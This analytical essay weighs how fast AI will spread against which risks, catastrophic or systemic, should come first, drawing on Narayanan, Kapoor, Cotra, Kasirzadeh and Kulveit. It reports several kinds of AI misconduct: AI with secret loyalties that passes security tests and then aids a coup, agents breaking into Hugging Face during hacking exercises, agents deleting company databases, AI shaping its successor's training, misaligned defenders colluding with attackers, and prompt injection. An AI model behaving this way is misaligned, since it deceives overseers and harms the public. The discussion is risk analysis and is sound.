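Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. If that happens and progress is still only about twice its old pace, the *AI 2027* camp will clearly have been wrong, because AI will have taken over most of the work without starting the runaway process the camp expects.

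## Does slow adoption protect against catastrophe if capabilities jump?

Suppose an AI company automates its AI research in 2027 and soon has a model far more capable than any before it. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect most hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to make full use of it. Whether that delay would prevent a catastrophe depends on who uses the model in the meantime and for what.

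### The case for slow diffusion

The obstacles differ at each of the four stages between a new AI method and a changed economy. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
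| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | Unreliability in real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety worries |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A jump in capabilities changes the first row immediately. The other three still take time, because somebody has to build a reliable product, people have to learn when to trust it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it.

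The main historical evidence for a long delay is Paul David's study of electric power in factories. Factories took forty years to gain much from it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" during that time, and firms in many industries had to experiment before anyone knew the best factory design.

Households also adopted new technologies slowly, even though they had no production lines to redesign. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of American homes, and the telephone took about six. But in Epoch's data, successful technologies have tended to spread faster since 1900, which is some reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did.

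In the August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, or 12–84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers. If AI made people 25% more productive during those minutes, as the study's figures imply, overall labour productivity would rise by 0.125–0.875%. Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024) presented the survey as a sign of very fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot cheaply. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC on some measures.

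Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor helped to list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the software used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had been using information that it wouldn't have when a prediction would be useful.

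The sepsis tool supports the rule that AI should earn trust on small tasks first. But it also shows how the rule can fail, because the tool passed its early tests and doctors discovered the problem only when they used it on patients.

### Programmers in 2025 and 2026

If diffusion has become much faster, this should be easiest to see in software. Programmers face few regulations, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) acknowledge in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that programmers have adopted AI exceptionally quickly. Some programmers describe a sudden change in late 2025. In *November Inflection*, a page on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, Simon Willison recalls that a slight improvement in models was enough for AI to solve many much harder problems. Adam Tornhill stopped writing code by hand at about that time, after almost four decades.

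AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. App stores also received more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

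People still had to decide what to build, review the code and release the product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. Both start at 1 and, for simplicity, matter equally. Finished output is then

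Y = (0.5X^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises finished output by 21%. Even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, unless people review more or AI takes over reviewing too.

A large enough jump in capabilities might let AI take over the reviewing. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would remove the limit. They say AI has reduced the work of writing code in software development, but people still choose what to build and answer for the result. They argue that societies can use laws and norms to keep people accountable even if AI becomes able to do these jobs. That makes the delay partly a choice, and companies and countries may choose differently.

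*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, found an even weaker effect on output. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6%. The effects are harder to see outside software. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", although this is an impression, not a measurement.

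Adoption inside a single company can be much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a program) within a year. The company put no limit on how much AI its engineers could use, and it reached the target in the tenth month. Developers completed about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and the gain grew with practice. It was largest in newer codebases and barely existed in the oldest ones, much as electric power did little for factories laid out for steam.

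He and colleagues also recorded what happened after a jump in capabilities. AI's share of the company's pull requests climbed from almost nothing to about 90%, and it rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the productivity gain from using AI wasn't clearly larger after that release, or after two others. The lack of a sudden rise in output supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. Still, ten months is very fast compared with the 40 years electrification took, even if this company was an unusually favourable case.

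The company also came to rely less on human checks. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated tools were soon reviewing more of the code than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers had to undo didn't rise, so the lighter checks may have been good enough. But the company seems to have accepted them because there was too much code to read, not because AI had already proved reliable. That risk may be acceptable for a business software company, but a busy hospital might be tempted to take it too.

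### Access and use

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think AI may be the fastest-spreading technology ever. They say Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital board may spend years choosing a sepsis predictor, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a figure that seemed right to Alexander, who practises medicine near San Francisco. The share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

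Some people think AI avoids many of the usual barriers to adoption because it is so general and, in some ways, so similar to a person. For example, a lawyer can consult it as they would a paralegal, without changing how the office works.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access isn't the same as use. Epoch AI notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. But in the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people join Instagram mainly because their friends are there, and that Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users. They also give less weight to surveys of doctors. One survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from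 11% the year before. That is far below 76%, so the surveys must be measuring different things.

Even people who already had access to better AI often didn't use it. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, could do many things that older models couldn't. Yet nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day, O'Reilly reports. Narayanan attributed this to how slowly people change their habits and learn new skills. But use of thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began selecting automatically when to use thinking, which suggests that usage had been low partly because people had to pick a model from a menu.

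Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* presents limited evidence that people probably now use AI much more intensively than before. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy is still more persuasive so far, because heavy use has produced only modest gains in finished work, even among programmers.

For catastrophic risks, though, hours of use may be the wrong measure, because a few minutes of use can matter a great deal if the decision is important enough. In April 2025, journalists reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to calculate its tariffs, which the government denied. Alexander and his colleagues point out that a staff member could have got the numbers from a chatbot in a single session.

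### The first adopter and the last

Suppose 99 out of 100 organisations wait 20 years before trusting a powerful AI with anything important, and one waits a week. The average wait is almost 20 years, but a disaster could happen next week if a single careless organisation can cause one.

In the debate between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra distinguished the last job that AI replaces from the first disaster it causes. AI replaces the last job only once every employer has adopted it (a "universal quantifier"), so the most conservative employers determine the date. The first disaster requires only one case (an "existential quantifier"), so the least cautious user may determine when it happens.

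Earlier technologies had careless first adopters too. A factory owner might wait decades to gain much from electric power, but a badly wired factory could burn down on the day it was connected. Such fires stayed local, so societies could learn from them and write better safety codes. A catastrophe requires a first adopter who can do damage far beyond their own organisation. Slow adoption reduces the number of people who could do this, but it doesn't limit the harm each could do.

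### Inside the company that built it

An AI company can use its own AI without waiting for the wider economy to adapt. Cotra worries about a company that uses its AI almost exclusively for research. It would sell enough to keep investors interested, but it wouldn't bother to perfect a personal assistant that would be much easier to build later, with better AI. Outsiders would see unimpressive products and conclude that AI was spreading slowly. A few years later, the company could release a system far more capable than outsiders expected from its earlier products.

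Narayanan agreed that some executives had openly described this strategy, but he thought companies had been forced to put much more work into products than they had hoped. The guide gives the example of OpenAI sending engineers to help customers use AI, including the tractor manufacturer John Deere and individual farmers. This is good evidence that companies aren't neglecting customers, but they could also be using AI heavily internally. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026.

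AI developers also seem to be checking some AI-written code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects, many of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active people may explain it. Review rates were lowest among "fleet operators", who apparently run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. However, these contributors were already getting fewer reviews than others before agents became common. Companies may also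 check their private training code more carefully than their public code.

The rule about earning trust on small tasks is hard to apply to this work. Each bug fix in a training program looks like a small task, but an AI that makes a thousand of them could gain considerable influence over how its successor is trained, even though nobody decided to trust it with that.

Harm can also begin during a test. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be completing OpenAI's hacking exercises. No outside organisation had to adopt them first, so the caution of hospitals and courts did nothing to prevent the break-in. Because the incident fell far short of a catastrophe, it also fits Narayanan's expectation that small failures will come before large ones.

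### People who don't wait for permission

Regulation doesn't slow terrorists and criminals, and many of them can also tolerate mistakes. An assistant that books the wrong flight one time in ten is almost useless to a travel agency, but a fraudster whose messages fail 99 times in 100 can send more. Poor reliability is one of the main obstacles to legitimate uses of AI, but it may therefore hinder criminals and terrorists less. It should matter more to them than it does in fraud when one mistake could alert the police or kill the plotters.

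A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of slow adoption from the effect of good defences. Suppose 10,000 people have access to a dangerous system, ten of them want to use it for mass murder, and each of the ten has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If only 5,000 people had access, and only five of them were would-be murderers, the chance would fall to about 4.9%. But people with a strong motive may be among the first to get access. If all ten would-be murderers were among the 5,000, halving adoption wouldn't lower the risk. Reducing each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% would cut the overall risk to about 1%, even if adoption stayed the same.

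Slow adoption of an AI system gives little protection against misuse unless it also keeps the most dangerous people from using it. Restricting access might do that, but ordinary institutional caution doesn't.

### Narayanan's replies

Narayanan doubts that an AI company could develop such a capable system mostly in private, because he thinks AI has to learn much real-world work by doing it. Companies would therefore have to deploy their systems at each stage, and outsiders would see the failures. Cotra suspects that practice on games, code and simulated tasks could replace much of this experience. For example, after ten million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Cotra used these numbers to illustrate what companies hope for, not as an estimate.

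The need for real-world experience probably protects people more against some AI skills than others. A company can simulate a computer network for an AI to attack much better than it can simulate a courtroom, with all its unwritten rules. AI research also happens largely on a company's own computers. So the need to learn by doing may delay an AI lawyer much more than an AI hacker or AI researcher, although the hacker and the researcher are more dangerous if they escape control.

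His second reply is that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model, at the point where an attacker tries to use its output to cause harm. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Kapoor give the example of phishing, where criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the person asking is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can still stop the attack, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

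This is the strongest of Narayanan's replies because it doesn't depend on attackers being slow. A good filter can stop even the first attacker. But organisations also have to adopt the defences, and slow diffusion can delay that. The guide describes air traffic control as stuck with mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. If criminals start using a new model within a week and hospitals need five years to install protection, slow adoption makes the hospitals less safe.

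Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan tells governments to promote diffusion, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. They want useful technology and protection to spread faster, so their case for safety can't rest on slow adoption alone.

Cotra also warned that if many AI systems are misaligned and very powerful, those defending a network might cooperate with those attacking it. In that case, faster adoption of AI by defenders wouldn't help and could make matters worse.

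Narayanan predicts that AI's effect on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside AI companies. In his July 2026 conference keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published, he said that no achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Data on layoffs support him so far. In 2025, New York began asking companies that announced mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none said it was. Companies may have reasons not to admit it, but it would be surprising for none to do so if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale.

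The same evidence has little bearing on sudden disasters because it concerns employers, who need customers, staff and legal permission before they can change how they work. To extend the prediction to catastrophic risks, Narayanan would also have to show that no AI system could do catastrophic harm until many employers had chosen to trust it. This is unproven. It might be true if dangerous skills can only come from long experience in the real world, or if defences are good enough to contain the least careful user, but slow adoption doesn't establish either condition.

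Narayanan and Kapoor think reports of badly supervised AI agents deleting company databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. They also say that one of the most critical gaps in the data is the lack of a way to detect a rise in poorly supervised, high-stakes use. Filling that gap would help regulators estimate how common carelessness is, but not how much damage the most careless user could do.

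## Does fast change always favour catastrophic risks, and slow change systemic ones?

People on both sides tend to associate fast change with catastrophe and slow change with systemic harm. If AI races ahead, they fear losing control of it, and if it spreads over decades, they fear inequality and a weaker press. A forecast of speed then seems to settle which risks should come first. But slow change can also end in catastrophe, and fast change can make systemic harms worse:

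| | Systemic harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Inequality grows over decades | People gradually lose all influence over society |
| Fast change | Job losses outrun retraining, and a few people seize power | Mass-casualty misuse, or loss of control over misaligned AI |

### Catastrophe in small steps

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. Small disruptions add up until society can no longer recover from a shock it might once have survived. Both accumulative and decisive risks are existential because either could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

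Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

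This case mixes slow and fast change. Many people are out of work because companies adopted AI too quickly for them to retrain, and the final collapse starts with an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on cyberattackers and other threat actors, while their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". Unlike Kasirzadeh, they doubt that such harms would end in an existential catastrophe.

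History gives them some support, since many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies depend on one another far more, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, because trade and supply chains largely recovered within a few years.

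### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower catastrophe that needs no attacker or sudden collapse. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs police officers who will follow orders.

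If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a major reason to look after people, and strikes and protests lose much of their force. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If the workers' share fell towards zero and no other income replaced their wages, companies would have little reason to make what ordinary people want.

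Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They point to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less tax from them. This outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But unlike a fully automated state, Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

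Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live more comfortably than today but have little say over where society is going. In the absolute kind, which could end in extinction, people struggle to afford food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources.

None of this requires misaligned AI. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, pass every audit and still help make most people irrelevant. This complicates the idea that systemic harms come first as long as people keep control of AI, because owners could control each system while humanity as a whole lost control of its future.

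Ordinary economic data might not give much warning either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A government that watched only wages might conclude that everything was going well.

### Would people let it happen?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary to the economy. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards monitoring machines. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. If they are right, gradual disempowerment will not progress far.

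Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect, since a company that waits for people to approve decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this where a person has to review every decision, but they expect lighter forms of supervision to survive. The two camps disagree about whether AI will become as good at supervising as people are. Strong AGI would be that good by the definition both accept, so a long timeline delays the danger but doesn't remove it.

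People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only the feedback that makes things worse and ignore resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects disempowerment to differ between countries. For example, the European Union's stronger protection for workers may help it absorb the shock.

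These cases show that people resist, but they don't establish that resistance succeeds. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this advantage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while AI still can't do most of the work.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social crisis before the technology exists, as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. So society might change suddenly even if the technology improved slowly.

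Davidson is less worried about gradual disempowerment than about faster disasters. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He suggests that people may deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas they might notice an AI takeover or a coup too late. He also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

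The factor of ten is only a guess, but having time to respond is a good reason to rank a slow catastrophe below a fast one. That reason holds only if people still have enough power to act when they notice the problem. They may also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment "a lot like 'slow takeoff'", meaning that it is gradual only compared with the standard scenario of a sudden takeover.

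### Systemic harms at high speed

Suppose AI eliminates an occupation with 100,000 workers, and colleges can retrain 10,000 of them a year. If the jobs disappear evenly over twenty years, 5,000 people need a new career each year, and all of them can start a course immediately. If the jobs disappear over two years, the colleges have retrained only 20,000 people by the end, and retraining the other 80,000 takes another eight years. Losing the same number of jobs faster leaves tens of thousands of people out of work for years, and it removes the option of letting the occupation shrink as older workers retire.

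Laws would fall further behind too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators were slow to act on social media even at the ordinary pace of change. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular social problem, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. The cause of a transport accident is usually much clearer, and governments have had over a century to develop transport safety standards. Faster change would give researchers less time to trace a harm to its cause.

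Elections have fixed dates, so if voters elect a government to a four-year term just before a one-year takeoff, they will not vote again until three years after the takeoff ends. By then, the most important decisions may be hard to reverse.

### From a technical lead to political power

People with very ambitious plans have always needed help from many others, who could refuse. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

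Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this protection. A president might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the president. The head of an AI company might build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that behaved normally in security tests but later helped with a coup. Or a few senior people might keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

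A fast takeoff makes this easier because it can put one company far ahead of its rivals. The technical lead might last only months, but the company could use that time to supply the army with AI that is secretly loyal to it. If that AI then helped to build its own successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the company might still control the army after its rivals had caught up technically.

*Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, a few months ahead of its rivals. The US government puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, the executives of Apex and one other company could seize control but don't need to, because their AI writes most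 of the council's proposals and filters the information its members see. The technical breakthrough is fast but the political change takes six years, so the scenario doesn't fit neatly into either row of the table.

Nobody has yet staged such a coup. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, that a takeoff might soon stall, and that competition could give everyone access to good AI. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rivals will soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. That would shorten any one company's lead, but a short lead has risks too, because more small groups could then disrupt a country's computer systems at a critical moment.

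### Is a dictatorship systemic or catastrophic?

Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power as a systemic harm. This makes sense if risks are classified by cause, because people would be using AI to advance their own interests. If they are classified by outcome, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could remove looks catastrophic. It would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, so it would be existential by Kasirzadeh's definition. Yet it might kill few people, and the AI would be obeying orders, so it is neither mass-casualty misuse nor loss of control over misaligned AI.

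Classifying extreme concentration of power as systemic or catastrophic can decide which category ranks first, even when the damage estimates stay the same. Suppose the expected damage is 60 units from extreme concentration of power, 100 from all other systemic harms, and 80 from misuse and misalignment together. Systemic harms come first by 160 to 80 if concentrated power counts as systemic, and catastrophic risks come first by 140 to 100 if it counts as catastrophic.

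If an AI-enabled coup counts as a systemic harm, a fast takeoff makes both systemic and catastrophic harms more urgent, and it is no longer obvious which group's urgency increases more.

A single event might also belong to both categories. A reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* commented that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then easily take power for itself, turning a human coup into a loss of control.

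One solution is to rank particular problems instead of categories. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration and power-seeking AI among its core problems, and puts gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse under "emerging priorities". Each group contains one problem usually called catastrophic and one that many people would call systemic.

### Different risks, different work

The two categories may still be useful, because they call for different work. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, with international monitoring of advanced AI like that for nuclear technology. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh wants many separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share their data, as financial regulators do. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. They want economists and political scientists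 to help track how much influence people still have, for instance by measuring the share of major business decisions made by AI.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, defences against one kind of risk can make the other worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market. Releasing models openly would spread power more widely, but might make a dangerous system impossible to contain.

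These are good reasons to keep the categories when planning work, but some of the work overlaps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk, yet recommends managing it largely by overseeing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Someone worried only about inequality might recommend the same. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want experts to check AI for secret loyalties, which is close to checking it for misalignment. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, which would appeal to anyone worried about monopolies.

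If a coup counts as a catastrophe, the conflict between defences can also be a choice between two catastrophic risks. Putting all advanced AI under one authority might reduce the risk of losing control of it but increase the risk that a few people use it to take over. The ranking of systemic and catastrophic risks wouldn't help a government make that choice.

### Long timelines are not enough

The argument that systemic harms should come first simply because strong AGI is decades away assumes that slow harms are recoverable, which Kasirzadeh disputes, as do Kulveit and colleagues. It also assumes that slow progress will continue, but a long wait could end in a fast takeoff and a seizure of power.

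A long timeline gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but they need working institutions to do it. Journalists must be free to report problems, voters must be able to remove a government, and workers need some bargaining power. Several of the harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, including the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding, damage these institutions. This is a strong reason to work on systemic harms early, but it is closer to Kasirzadeh's reasoning than to Narayanan and Kapoor's, since the harms then matter partly because they could end in an irrecoverable catastrophe.

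## What evidence have proponents said would change their minds, and has it appeared?

Narayanan and Kapoor have named about ten findings that would count against their view. Most come from April 2025, when Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would distinguish between their two worldviews. By late 2026, several of these findings had partly appeared, but none had clearly appeared in full.

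Narayanan told Cotra that ordinary forecasting questions, which need a clear yes or no answer, are too narrow to settle the disagreement. He would prefer that each side list what it expects to see, so that researchers can gather data and people can judge which list fits better. He said his claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development is too vague for a site like Metaculus, but that people can still test it this way.

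The method works only if people can agree on what the data show, and so far they often can't. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that as evidence about adoption accumulates, each camp becomes more certain of its own interpretation. They also call the core of their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. The claim is that a long chain of steps connects AI's abilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many of those steps.

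Weak claims are hard to refute, so it matters whether a finding would change a forecast, the whole framework or the order of the risks. If a reliable AI assistant arrived ten years early, the forecast would be wrong, but the sequence of steps could still hold. The ranking might not change either, since it depends mostly on whether people can keep control of AI.

### Agents that work without supervision

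Cotra asked how Narayanan would react if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box and could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want it. He said it would "definitely be a big shift". When GPT-4 came out, people expected such agents almost immediately, but about half a dozen barriers got in the way. They included unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them. If developers overcame all the barriers within a year or two, even for one application, Narayanan would want to understand how.

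Two products now nominally fit the description. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026, and Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* that subscribers paying $20 a month got access on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

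These numbers show that many people want an assistant like this, but they don't measure how often it books the right flight. Narayanan and Kapoor have rejected similar sign-up figures for ChatGPT as evidence of real use. The reliability measurements in Narayanan's keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published in July, are too old to cover either product. The condition is partly met, because the products arrived in time but it isn't clear that they work well enough.

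Long tasks are hard to complete reliably because errors add up. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes the whole task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If it does every step three times and goes with the majority, and its mistakes are independent, it gets each step right 99.3% of the time and the whole task 93% of the time, at three times the cost. If it makes the same mistake every time, repeating the steps adds the same cost without improving reliability.

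Cotra therefore asked about a second kind of agent, one that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding but triple-checked everything, which made it too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no evidence that developers could make agents reliable just by spending more on computing.

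In April 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a large group of collaborators launched CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks in the real world. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes its first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. The team warned Apple a month before announcing the result, because agents like this could fill the store with spam.

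That result is impressive, but an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single test. The agents that tried to reproduce unpublished AI research also failed with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of money. The condition about an expensive but reliable agent has not been met.

Cotra suspects that AI's reliability could improve suddenly. She thinks AI is already superhuman at some tasks but still worse than people at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once it matches people at both, developers may no longer need to remove errors one by one. Narayanan replied that a long delay was the most likely outcome but "not logically required". A sudden improvement would therefore refute his forecast about agents but not the framework.

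### Skills learned in the laboratory

Evidence about how AI learns could more easily undermine the framework, which relies partly on the idea that AI has to learn much real work by doing it. Narayanan told Cotra it would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" if training on games carried over well to open-ended tasks, or if somebody built truly convincing simulations. He said the most convincing experiment would be to have an AI develop a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

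Narayanan guessed that better reasoning wouldn't make up for a poor grasp of context, and said that experimental evidence to the contrary would shift his views. He tests each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors with it and letting it go first, so he always wins. When he asked why he was so good at the game, a model might suggest that he could read robot minds. It failed to recognise that the real game requires both players to move at once, which is impossible when they take turns in a chat. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini identified that he was choosing moves to beat it, but it still mixed up the turns.

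Outsiders can't test this properly because they don't know what a company trained its models on. If a model drafts a good legal complaint, it may have transferred skills from programming or been trained on thousands of legal complaints. Cotra raised this problem herself. One way around it is to teach a model a language missing from its training data, using only a phrasebook, and see whether it becomes fluent. Researchers have tried a version of this, but Cotra found it unsatisfying because the model didn't have to become truly fluent.

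Williams recounts that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but the proof doesn't settle the question either. It is in tension with Narayanan's keynote four months earlier, in which he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human scientists. But a computer can check every step of a proof and reward correct ones, much as it can in a game, while nothing similar can check a wedding plan. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about fields where work can't be checked this way, so for now the transfer condition can't be tested from outside the companies.

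### Trust inside companies

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that he had full access to AI companies' internal records and saw AI rise quickly to the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

Outsiders have since learned a little about what those records contain, mainly from Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The estimate doesn't cover purchasing or finance, and leading a task under supervision gives AI less authority than Cotra had in mind. The condition is partly met, and change has been quick in the direction that would worry Narayanan.

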